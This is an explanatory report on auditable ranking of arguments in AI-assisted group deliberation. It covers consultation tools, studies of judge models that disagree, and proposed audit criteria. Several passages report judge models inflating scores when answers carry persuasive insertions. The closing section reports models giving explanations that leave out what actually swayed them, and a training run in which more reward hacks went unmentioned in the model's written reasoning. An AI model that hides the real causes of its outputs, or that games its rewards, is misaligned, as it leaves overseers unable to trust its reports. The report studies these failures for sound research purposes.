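# Auditable argument ranking in AI-assisted group deliberation

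## How arguments come to be ranked in group deliberation

Group deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who are making a decision together or hope to influence someone else's. A jury deliberates in one room. Governments organise deliberation on a larger scale. A public consultation invites anyone to write in about a proposal, a citizens' assembly brings a sample of residents together for discussion, and online platforms let thousands of people post ideas and react to one another's.

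Argument ranking orders the reasons given in a deliberation so that a participant or official with limited time knows what to read first. Language models increasingly do this ranking. A ranking is auditable if an outsider can recompute it from recorded inputs and trace each argument's place to the inputs that produced it. Having a model read a whole debate and return an order does not produce an auditable ranking, but researchers have begun to propose methods that would.

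### The selection problem

In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what the city of Bowling Green could become. Anyone could post an idea on a website and vote other people's ideas up or down. PBS reported that nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes in 33 days, and Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports 3,940 distinct ideas. The average participant therefore cast roughly 130 votes and reacted to about one idea in thirty, so some method was needed to select which ideas each person saw.

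*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes two ways for a platform to present ideas. It can show everybody the same ranked list, as a search engine does, or send different ideas to different people, as the voting platform Polis does. The short list that a participant sees is called a slate. Either choice affects later discussion because these platforms run in a loop: people submit ideas, others react, the platform displays a digest of the reactions, and the digest prompts new ideas. An idea that starts at the bottom of the list collects few reactions, and a list built from reactions will then tend to keep it there. Grossi suggests that a good ranking might deliberately lift ideas that few people have seen, but considers how to formalize this criterion an open question.

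A citizens' assembly avoids much of the problem by staying small. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*), so nearly everyone affected is left out. If the organisers invite written submissions from the public to make up for this, they again face the problem of reading them all.

Consultation responses are usually read by civil servants, who also have limited attention. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government's in-house AI team. In the traditional method of selection, which long predates language models, a team reads a subset of the responses, lists the recurring themes, and then goes through every response, marking which themes it contains. The final summary reports how often each theme came up,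 so an argument that fits none of the themes is almost entirely lost.

The people who build the tools think the order of arguments matters a great deal for the decision. Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* calls theme rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations", and the Incubator's evaluation team would worry more about a top theme slipping to third place than about a count of 280 that should have been 300. Beth Noveck, who trains public servants in running consultations, argues more generally in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

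### Language models in current use

Between March and May 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted the public about children's lives online, including a minimum age for social media. It received 116,211 responses across several questionnaires, panel surveys and email, according to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026). Of these, 24,534 came through the full questionnaire, and DSIT analysed their free-text answers with Consult, a tool built by the Incubator. Consult first proposed themes. Officials checked them against actual responses, rewrote inaccurate themes and removed irrelevant or repetitive ones. Consult then assigned responses to the final themes and counted them. DSIT had already run the whole process once, around the halfway mark, on roughly the first 12,000 responses. It used the themes from that run to inform the final analysis,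 and used flags and manual checks to catch anything new.

In the resulting table of the benefits of social media, social connection ranks first. Support for neurodivergent and disabled children ranks ninth, in the band DSIT labels "very few" (5% of responses or less). This may well be an accurate measure of how many people raised the point, but it doesn't show whether anyone had a good answer to it. DSIT seems aware of this limitation, since officials read 279 email submissions one by one and sometimes highlighted a single respondent's insight. The department gives the impact on disabled children as an example of a perspective it did not want to lose.

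Twenty days after the consultation closed, the government announced that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s. The support it cites in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) is given as percentages of people in favour, such as the nine in ten parents who backed a ban. So it is hard to tell how much the theme tables contributed to that decision.

Consult's counting has performed fairly well in testing. For the Incubator's evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and their corrections moved a theme by half a rank on average. However, the reviewers started from boxes that Consult had already ticked, which probably encouraged agreement, and the comparison of ranks excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Minority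 arguments are likely to be among the excluded themes, and Enríquez and colleagues note that language models' summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints.

For the Bowling Green ideas, Warren County used a different tool, Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed it to sort statements and votes into topics, themes and areas of alignment. Other systems have a model write the text that people react to. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a project with over 2,500 Americans, in which participants voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), drafts a statement of common ground for a group to endorse.

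These systems sort arguments by topic, frequency or agreement. Ranking arguments by how well they hold up against the others is a separate task, which can be given to a language model in two quite different ways.

### Two routes to an order

The simpler way to rank forty arguments from a debate is to give them all to a language model and ask for a ranking. This produces a holistic verdict, which is an order with no recorded intermediate steps. The model may generate an explanation if asked, but nobody can recompute the order from it.

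The other route splits the task into pairs of arguments. For each pair, the model gives an attack score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first argument undermines the second. Forty arguments require 1,560 scores, because each argument is scored as an attacker of each of the other 39. A published formula then uses the scores to calculate each argument's strength, which determines the ranking. This last step doesn't involve a model, so the same scores always give the same ranking. *GRASP* (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation; Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind.

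Both routes rely on a judge model, the language model that evaluates the arguments, and a bad judge will still produce bad scores on the second route. The routes differ in how large a judgement one has to take on trust. Misra and colleagues argue that this difference matters because judge models disagree, and when they do, the choice of model determines which arguments people see and which they ignore.

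An organiser may not be able to decide how to use a model from technical testing alone. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four methods of reading documents with language models on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) concludes from their work that the choice is a governance decision because it shapes the evidence on which a government will act.

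### Attack, defence and support

A small example can introduce the terms needed for the second route. A town is debating whether to close its high street to cars on Saturdays. One resident argues for closure because children would be safer (A). A shopkeeper objects that customers who drive would go elsewhere (B). Someone else cites a survey in which most customers said they came on foot (C). A parent adds that a car hit a child there last spring (D).

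Argument A is for closing the street, and B attacks it. C defends A by attacking B, which weakens a reason against closing the street but gives no reason to close it. D supports A directly. Defence and support are easy to confuse, but the difference matters in practice. In their main experiments, Misra and colleagues calculate defence from the attack scores alone, so D's support would add nothing to A's strength.

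An argument graph is a set of arguments with arrows showing which ones attack or support others. People without training can apparently read simple versions. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a discussion tool in which a language model maps the arguments during the conversation. The twelve people who tried it found the map easy to follow, although one found the tool's other panels easier to understand.

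Each arrow in the graph has an attack score. Suppose that B's attack on A has a score of 0.7, and that another resident warns that displaced traffic would endanger children in the side streets. If the judge model gives this second attack on A a score of 0.4, the total incoming attack on A is 1.1. A gradual semantics is a formula that uses the whole graph to compute a number for every argument, called its structural score. Ordering the arguments by this score gives the structural ranking.

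Misra and colleagues also define a yes-or-no condition, structural sufficiency, that conveys the idea behind the numbers. An argument meets it if every one of its attackers in the graph has an attacker of its own. With only the first four arguments in the graph, A passes because C attacks B, A's only attacker. B fails because nothing attacks C. C and D pass because they have no attackers. Once the side-street warning is added, A fails until another argument attacks the warning.

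### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau is a common measure of how similarly two judge models rank the same arguments, and for four arguments it is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the first model orders the street arguments D, A, C, B and the second orders them A, D, B, C. Tau depends on how many of the six possible pairs of arguments both models put in the same order.

| Pair | Higher in the first ordering | Higher in the second ordering | Same? |
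|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | D | A | no |
| B and C | C | B | no |
| B and D | D | D | yes |
| C and D | D | D | yes |

Tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs that match, which here is 0.67, or four of the six. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs match, as would happen on average with two random orderings.

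Tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, which can mislead when people read only the top. A third ordering, D, C, A, B, differs from the first by a single swap, so their tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. But if each participant's slate holds two arguments, the first ordering shows D and A while the third shows D and C. The first and second orderings have a much lower tau, yet they would put the same two arguments on the slate. Misra and colleagues therefore also report how much the top three and top five places overlap.

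### What a ranking might track

Two rankings can agree perfectly and both be useless for the purpose at hand, so it helps to specify what the order should reflect. It could reflect at least four things, and C, the claim that most customers come on foot, can illustrate all of them.

Whether C is true is separate from whether anyone has good evidence for it. A survey of thirty people on one sunny Saturday is poor evidence even if C is true. Persuasiveness is a third property, and it depends on the audience. Residents might be unmoved by a survey but moved by the shopkeeper's picture of an empty shop. A fourth is whether C has survived the objections people raised against it. A false claim with weak evidence can meet this standard if nobody in the room questions it.

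Structural scores measure how well an argument survives objections. Misra and colleagues state that their score does not measure truth, persuasiveness or human preference, and they warn that anyone who reads it as one of these could rely on it where they should not. The theme counts in a consultation summary instead measure how many people made each point.

Whether an argument survives also depends on which objections participants raised. Under the older notion of global sufficiency, an argument must withstand the objections one could reasonably anticipate. Structural sufficiency considers only the attacks present in the graph, which is why C passes however bad the survey was. This limitation is more serious for a consultation than for a debate. In open comment periods, as Enríquez and colleagues observe, participants broadcast their views without engaging with the alternatives, so the submissions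 contain few replies. To rank them by survival, a system has to use a model to identify which submissions undermine which others, and some of the objections that determine whether an argument survives will then be ones that no participant directed at it.

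## What happens when a model ranks the arguments directly

There is no known correct ranking of the arguments in a debate, so it is hard to tell whether a model's ranking is right. A weaker test is to give the same debate to several models and check whether they rank the arguments in the same order.

### The StructDebate test

Misra and colleagues built a dataset called StructDebate to run this test. They took 50 motions from a public debate archive, on subjects from the minimum wage to embryo editing, and had five language models write 7,000 arguments for and against them. Each motion has a pool of 40 short arguments that the models wrote outside any debate. Each model also debated itself once on every motion, which produced 250 debates of ten turns and 20 arguments each. Only the opposing side had instructions to address the previous argument.

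The instructions required plain, analytical prose without metaphors, quotations or citations. Style was therefore less likely to sway the judges than in a real consultation, where some people write angrily and others attach spreadsheets.

Six other models acted as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. Each judge received all the arguments in a debate and had to give a holistic verdict by listing the arguments' labels in ranked order, with every label appearing once and no commentary.

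Misra and colleagues compared the judges' rankings two at a time. Kendall's tau averaged 0.337 for the pools and 0.309 for the debates, so two judges ordered about two-thirds of the pairs of arguments the same way, compared with half by chance. In a pool of 40 arguments, two judges typically disagreed about 258 of the 780 pairs.

Two judges' top fives overlapped by 42% in the pools and 47% in the debates, so two slates of five would share about two arguments. The pool figure is far above the 12.5% that random lists would give, but switching judges would still change most of the arguments a participant sees. Misra and colleagues did not have people rank the same arguments, so their figures don't show whether human adjudicators would agree more often.

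In one of their examples, the motion is to require warrants for searches instead of allowing stop-and-frisk, in which police stop and search people in the street without a warrant. One argument in favour is that warrants put the power to search under a process with independent oversight instead of leaving it to an officer's discretion, which makes it harder for electoral pressure or internal quotas to turn searches into unofficial policy. Llama 4 Scout ranked this argument 5th of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked it 7th, while DeepSeek V3.2 ranked it 17th, MiMo-V2-Flash 19th and GPT-5.2 Chat last. Misra and colleagues list no direct ranking from Gemini 3 Flash.

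They chose this argument because their method places it first or second for all six judges, so the spread may be wider than average. Four other examples follow the same pattern. In one, an argument about using blockchain to run a youth-weighted voting system ranked anywhere from 17th to 39th of 40. Some of the disagreement seems to reflect consistent differences between the models rather than noise, because in four of the five examples GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash both ranked the argument in the bottom fifth of the list, within three places of each other.

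### Attempts to fix the ranking by prompting

The judges may have been applying different standards. To test this, Misra and colleagues added a definition of structural sufficiency to the prompt and told the judges to ignore truth, persuasiveness, style and their own opinions.

| | Pools of 40 | Debates of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, original prompt | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Tau, with the definition | 0.393 | 0.064 |
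| Top-five overlap, original prompt | 42% | 47% |
| Top-five overlap, with the definition | 24% | 30% |

In the pools, the judges now agreed slightly more about the whole order but much less about the top five. In the debates, their agreement fell almost to chance level. A tau of 0.064 means that two judges put 53% of pairs in the same order.

One might expect the opposite, because the debates contain actual replies for a judge to trace and the pools do not. Misra and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but it possibly occurred because the prompt also gave each argument's turn number. One judge could rank late arguments first because nobody has answered them, while another could rank early arguments first because later turns defend them. Their rankings would then be nearly opposite.

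Misra and colleagues also measured how far the most distant judge was from a consensus of all six, by counting the pairs of arguments that the judge and the consensus ordered differently. With the definition in the prompt, they report an average of 3,597 such pairs in the pools. That figure can't be right, because forty arguments make only 780 pairs, so the dramatic contrast they draw from it is unreliable too. The tau of 0.393 doesn't have this problem, since it is consistent with the share of mismatched pairs that they report separately.

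Misra and colleagues also tried two prompts with more everyday standards. In one, the judge was to act as an expert debate adjudicator and consider logic, impact and relevance. In the other, it was to decide which arguments outweigh the others, rank fallacies lower, and favour the more detailed of two similar arguments. Both prompts lowered tau substantially, although the tops of the lists overlapped slightly more. Misra and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not make direct ranking reliable. Three alternative prompts are thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the results show that a seemingly sensible clarification can make the ranking worse.

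### Order, length and the size of the debate

Judges could also agree with each other and all be wrong. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, therefore compared models' rankings with a fixed reference. They used debates whose attacks and supports were already mapped: the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, and 19 shorter debates from Debatepedia, an online collection of pros and cons. A formula called QuAD turned each map into a reference ranking. QuAD starts every argument's score at 0.5, raises it for each supporter, lowers it for each attacker, and gives weak attackers less influence than strong ones. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) then ranked the arguments from the text alone.

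With a plain request, the models barely beat chance. Their average tau with the reference was 0.09 on Debatepedia and 0.08 on the play. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and showing three worked examples raised these figures to 0.42 and 0.26. Even with this prompt, the models did worse on the longer acts of the play. Tau was 0.35 for the act with 11 arguments, but 0.19 and 0.25 for the acts with 33 and 39.

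Sanayei and colleagues then shuffled the arguments they gave Llama 3 70B, without changing the map of attacks and supports. With the better prompt, tau fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on Debatepedia and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play. These drops are only suggestive, because a shuffled conversation is harder for anyone to follow and the results varied by about 0.1 between shuffles. But consultation responses don't arrive as a conversation, so the shuffled version is arguably the better guide to how a model would handle them.

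An argument's length and position also affected how well the models ranked it. With the plain prompt, they matched the reference best among the shortest quarter of arguments (0.38) and worst among the moderately long ones (0.08). The better prompt removed the difference by length, but the models still did worst on arguments from the opening quarter of a debate, at 0.29 against 0.53 or more for the rest. These figures are rough because a quarter of a typical Debatepedia debate is only about three arguments. They also measure accuracy, so they don't show that models favour short or late arguments.

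### How steady judge models are in general

Researchers have studied judge models much more closely on the simpler task of deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. A model that is inconsistent when comparing two answers is unlikely to rank forty arguments more consistently.

The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. One check swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the verdict changed. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of items in MT-Bench, where the correct label is a human preference, and on 17% in JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers.

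Running a judge twice in the same order won't expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time. In this kind of test, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 judge models, though critics used to fault such models for preferring longer answers.

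Judges struggle most when arguments are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, in which a single model had written all the answers. StructDebate's arguments follow a common template and are probably close in quality too, so its judges may look worse than they would on a real consultation's mix of careful and careless submissions. People also find such cases difficult. The study's human annotators were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

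Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models each judge the same 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict. Presentation order varied at random between runs, so this figure reflects both chance and the effect of position. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the pairs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time.

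A consultation may also change its judge model partway through. If an organiser runs the analysis twice, as DSIT did, a newer model could easily come out in between. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested such replacements on fixed answers in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next never produced a reliable gain in accuracy, and the newest release they tested, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

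No judge came first on all four of their datasets. Norman and colleagues found even larger shifts in rank between tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore a weak reason to choose a model for ranking arguments.

### Persuasive wording and the judging of summaries

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, set out a standard for models that help decide legal cases. Like a judge, such a model must be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the more skilful advocate. The same standard would suit a model that ranks arguments for the public, since some people are more practised writers than others.

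In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on mathematics, where persuasive language should not affect scores. They added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions, such as claims that an expert had validated the work or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 models were susceptible, and scores rose by up to 8%, though most increases were smaller. When appeals to consistency worked, they raised scores by 3.6% on average, while appeals to pity usually failed. Warning the judge about persuasion only partly reduced the effect.

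An effect of two or three per cent would hardly matter if arguments differed widely in quality, but it could easily change the order of arguments of similar quality. Hwang and colleagues found that larger models were not much less susceptible. Suttle and Lillis, however, cite other work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so newer judges may do better. The mathematics result also doesn't fully apply to a consultation, where a respondent who mentions hardship or professional experience may be giving a relevant reason that a judge would be wrong to ignore.

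Models also judge the summaries that officials read in place of the arguments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a public question, then rated a summary of other people's opinions on how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policy-making. General-purpose models were given the same opinions and summaries, and the correlation between their ratings and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4.

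A small model trained on such ratings reached about 0.48. Only one person rated each item, so part of the remaining gap is human variation that no judge could predict. Averaging over many ratings seems to help. When the trained model ranked five summarising systems by their average scores, its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

Standard automatic scores for summaries compare wording or general meaning, and often agree poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) build one argument graph from a European Parliament debate and another from its summary, rather than giving the summary an overall verdict. They can then check, for example, whether a proposal that met with more opposition than support in the debate still does so in the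 summary.

This replaces one hard judgement with many small ones, which are not easy either. When three specialists in EU politics classified pairs of statements as attack, support or neither, their agreement was only fair to moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.30 and 0.54. On that scale, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Would a better set-up solve the problem?

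Misra and colleagues assigned every argument in StructDebate one of six angles, and two judges ordered 30% to 35% of pairs within a single angle differently, about as many as they did overall. If the judges had disagreed mainly because one model favored legal arguments and another economic ones, they should have agreed much more when comparing legal arguments alone. The judges also don't seem to have given much weight to whether an argument survives attack, since their direct rankings had almost no correlation with the total incoming attack on each argument.

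A clear criterion may still help if the judge is shown how to apply it. The prompt that worked best for Sanayei and colleagues included worked examples, and Feng and colleagues found that having a judge write its own rubric first cut inconsistency between swapped pairs by 16%. Misra and colleagues tried neither, so their results don't rule out that better prompting would help.

Stronger models would probably agree more too, though perhaps not by much. Two of the StructDebate judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were also in the study by Norman and colleagues. They came seventh and thirteenth of 21 on JudgeBench, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.55, against 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But JudgeBench has right answers that strong models can converge on. On MT-Bench, which relies on human preferences, all 21 models scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and the strongest were only slightly ahead of the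 weakest. Ranking arguments about stop-and-frisk seems closer to MT-Bench in this respect.

It is less clear how much explicit reasoning would help. Norman and colleagues switched it off in the models that had it. Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning helped slightly, but the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse on Debatepedia than all four general-purpose models that Sanayei and colleagues tested.

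The newest judges in these studies date from spring 2026, so the figures don't cover models released between then and December. Repeating the direct-ranking test with six new judges would take only 1,800 calls, because StructDebate has 300 pools and debates in all.

The remaining reply is that an organiser could average several judges' rankings, which deserves more attention than Misra and colleagues give it. They computed a consensus of the six direct rankings, but only to measure how far each judge's ranking was from it. They did not examine how much the consensus would change with six other models.

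A rough estimate is possible from their figures. In the pools, the average rank correlation between two single judges (Spearman's rho, which also runs from −1 to 1) was 0.425. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool for predicting the reliability of pooled ratings, gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of k judges:

k × 0.425 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.425)

For panels of six, this is 2.55 / 3.125, or about 0.82. When Misra and colleagues compute rankings from attack scores, they report 0.78 between single judges. A panel of direct rankers might therefore be about as reproducible as a single judge scoring attacks, using six calls per pool instead of 1,560. The estimate assumes that models agree as much across panels as within them, which a real test would have to confirm.

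Even when a panel's rankings are reproducible, its models can make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that taking five votes instead of one from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong on the same items. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. Feng and colleagues reported more positive results, with improvements of up to 15% from panels. But even if the average ranking were stable, someone whose argument came 31st would have only six lists to look at, with no record of the steps that produced them.

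## The case for exposing the steps of a ranking

Whether a ranking needs a record of its steps depends on what participants have a right to expect, and agreement statistics cannot settle that. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) discuss deliberative polls, in which people vote after considering the arguments, in *Rules Before Oracles*. They hold that a binding process should not use a ranking that participants cannot check, however good it is.

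Applied to holistic verdicts, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ranking allocates attention.
2. Whoever runs the ranking owes the people it affects a reason they can check.
3. A holistic verdict does not supply such a reason.
4. The organiser should therefore record the steps of the ranking and open them to inspection.

### Attention and the duty to give reasons

Ranking allocates attention. Grossi describes displaying ideas on a platform as a way to manage participants' attention, and compares the algorithms behind it to the rules of order that govern who speaks in a parliament. Order can also affect how fair a process seems. Enríquez and colleagues cite a finding that participants felt better represented when comments were ordered from views similar to their own to views different from their own. But the effect of a ranking is hard for participants to notice. Syed and colleagues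 point out that no single slate looks censored, because the missing reasons never appear.

The duty to give a checkable reason needs more defence. Syed and colleagues observe that the vote count is public, but the slate of arguments behind the votes usually isn't. They also appeal to parliamentary procedure. People who disagree about everything else can accept a rule about who speaks next because it doesn't depend on what the speaker will say. But they can accept it only if they know it in advance and can see the chair apply it.

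The duty to show how arguments were ranked seems to come from the combination of a public decision and the lack of an alternative. Selection alone can't create it, because a newspaper editor chooses among readers' letters without giving reasons and most people don't feel wronged. A rejected letter can go to another newspaper. A civil servant who picks out the themes of a consultation may not give reasons either, but a resident who wants to keep the high street open to cars has only one council to persuade.

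Two groups could claim to be owed an explanation of a ranking. Syed and colleagues mostly have in mind voters who ask why a slate contains what it does. People whose arguments were ranked near the bottom arguably have a stronger complaint, and they are also better placed to make it because they know what the other participants didn't see.

### Five operations that opacity removes

Syed and colleagues list five things that a civic process needs to be able to do, and argue that an opaque ranking makes each of them impossible. They base their case on these needs rather than on transparency as a general value.

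*Recomputation* means getting the same slate from the same inputs. A participant can do this with arithmetic if the formula and evidence are public. If the ranker was trained on people's past behaviour, the participant would need the model, its parameters, the exact inputs used at the time and any personal profile it drew on. Even if the operator released all of this, outsiders could not confirm that it was the version that produced the slate.

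*Attribution* means finding the input that made a slate wrong. In the street example, the shopkeeper's objection might rank low because the judge model gave a high score to the survey's attack on it. A trained ranker has no comparable score to single out, because its output depends on its training data as a whole.

*Explanation* means telling a voter why a slate contains what it does. Syed and colleagues insist that the explanation be the computation itself, so that it can't differ from how the slate was chosen.

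A published rule lets people *contest* a slate and settle the dispute. An objector can show that a count is wrong, show that a link between two arguments is wrong, or argue openly for a different rule. Without a published rule, every complaint about a slate becomes an unresolved grievance against the operator.

*Bounded drift* means that the ranking method changes only when someone edits it, and that the edit is visible. A trained ranker can change whenever its operator retrains it or its users behave differently.

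These points apply more to a social media feed than to a holistic verdict. A judge model that reads a debate once uses no personal profiles that must be kept private. An organiser could use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and publish the version, settings, prompt and arguments. Outsiders could then rerun the ranking and should usually get the same order. This would largely restore recomputation and limit drift.

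Documenting a holistic verdict would not let people attribute its results to particular inputs or contest them. The shopkeeper could confirm that the model ranked the objection 31st, but would have no intermediate score to dispute. The premise about holistic verdicts therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that a well-documented verdict can be reproducible but still can't be traced to the inputs that produced each result.

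### Seven criteria and their tests

Syed and colleagues turn these operations into seven criteria for a mechanism that selects arguments. Each criterion has a test that an auditor could run.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same evidence and settings give the same slate | Run the mechanism twice on a frozen copy of the data and compare, including ties |
| Evidence locality | An argument's score depends only on that argument and a declared set of neighbours | Change something outside that set and check that the score stays the same |
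| Author blindness | The score ignores who wrote an argument, though it may count how many different people stand behind a link | Shuffle the authors' identities and check that the ranking stays the same |
| Semantic abstinence | The mechanism does not read the arguments when it selects them | Replace every text with a code and check that the slate stays the same |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can rebuild a past slate from the archive | Rebuild one, including the state of the debate at that moment |
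| Contestability | Every score breaks down into named parts that come from public records | List the parts with their evidence and values, and check that they add up to the score |
| Configurability | Each participant controls the settings | Give two participants different settings and check that each gets a different, correct slate |

They say that a learned ranker fails four of the seven because of how it is built, although their own table marks it as failing six. They propose ranking arguments by participants' endorsements instead. This rule meets all seven but reduces coverage by about three percentage points in their simulations.

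Only some of these criteria follow from the duty to give a checkable reason. For example, a formula could give extra weight to doctors, and anyone could still recompute and challenge the ranking. Author blindness needs a separate argument about equality, and semantic abstinence needs one about authority. Syed and colleagues make the argument about authority. They argue that a system that works out which arguments survive is deciding which arguments voters should stop considering, and that a civic process shouldn't hand that decision to a machine.

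GRASP also falls short of this standard. It fails evidence locality because its formula lets a change in one argument affect scores across the whole graph. It is less clear whether GRASP fails semantic abstinence. The ranking step uses only stored attack scores, so replacing the texts with codes after scoring would not change the ranking. But a judge model has to read the arguments to produce those scores, and GRASP's purpose is to decide which arguments survive. One can therefore accept the case for recording the steps of a ranking and still reject the ban on models reading the arguments, as Misra and colleagues in effect do.

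Recording the steps also makes the judge model's work easier to check, because anyone can read two short arguments and judge whether one undermines the other. Hardly anyone can check an ordering of forty arguments as a whole.

### Why a model's explanation is not the computation

An organiser who asks the judge model for its reasons may not learn how it produced the ranking. A model that has just ranked forty arguments can readily write a paragraph on why one of them came last, but it does so in a further computation, with the finished ranking as part of the input. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees a link between this computation and whatever produced the original answer. The model could be constructing a plausible story from the answer alone.

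Eftekharizadeh gave small open models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then had to explain their choice, three of the four tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that the models had no access to the real cause when explaining, since a model might draw on it without naming it. Either way, a participant who asks a model why it ranked an argument low may get an explanation that leaves out the real cause.

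Judge models can also be swayed by information that they leave out of their justifications. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly justify the choice. The researchers gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual answers, swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the text with the recent date, but GPT-4o never mentioned the date. On creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and that model never mentioned the date either.

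One exception was Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 57% of its justifications for factual answers but in only 5% for creative writing, although the labels swayed it about equally in both. These are older models, and a brief justification has little room to list every influence. Still, *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern, and consultation responses often carry this kind of label. Marioriyad and colleagues also found that judges favoured texts attributed to experts and educated people.

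Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the working could be part of the computation rather than just a description of it. The evidence for this is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models often keep reasoning after settling on an answer. Ranking forty arguments probably does require some working, which is a reason to expect a reasoning model's working to be faithful on this task.

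Later training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An organiser who relies on written reasoning would therefore have to recheck it with each new model.

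Still, a model's stated reasons can help predict its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

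But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Explanations will probably improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling of model size with a 12-point rise in faithfulness, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that targeted training can make models describe themselves more accurately, though it sometimes reduces their general ability.

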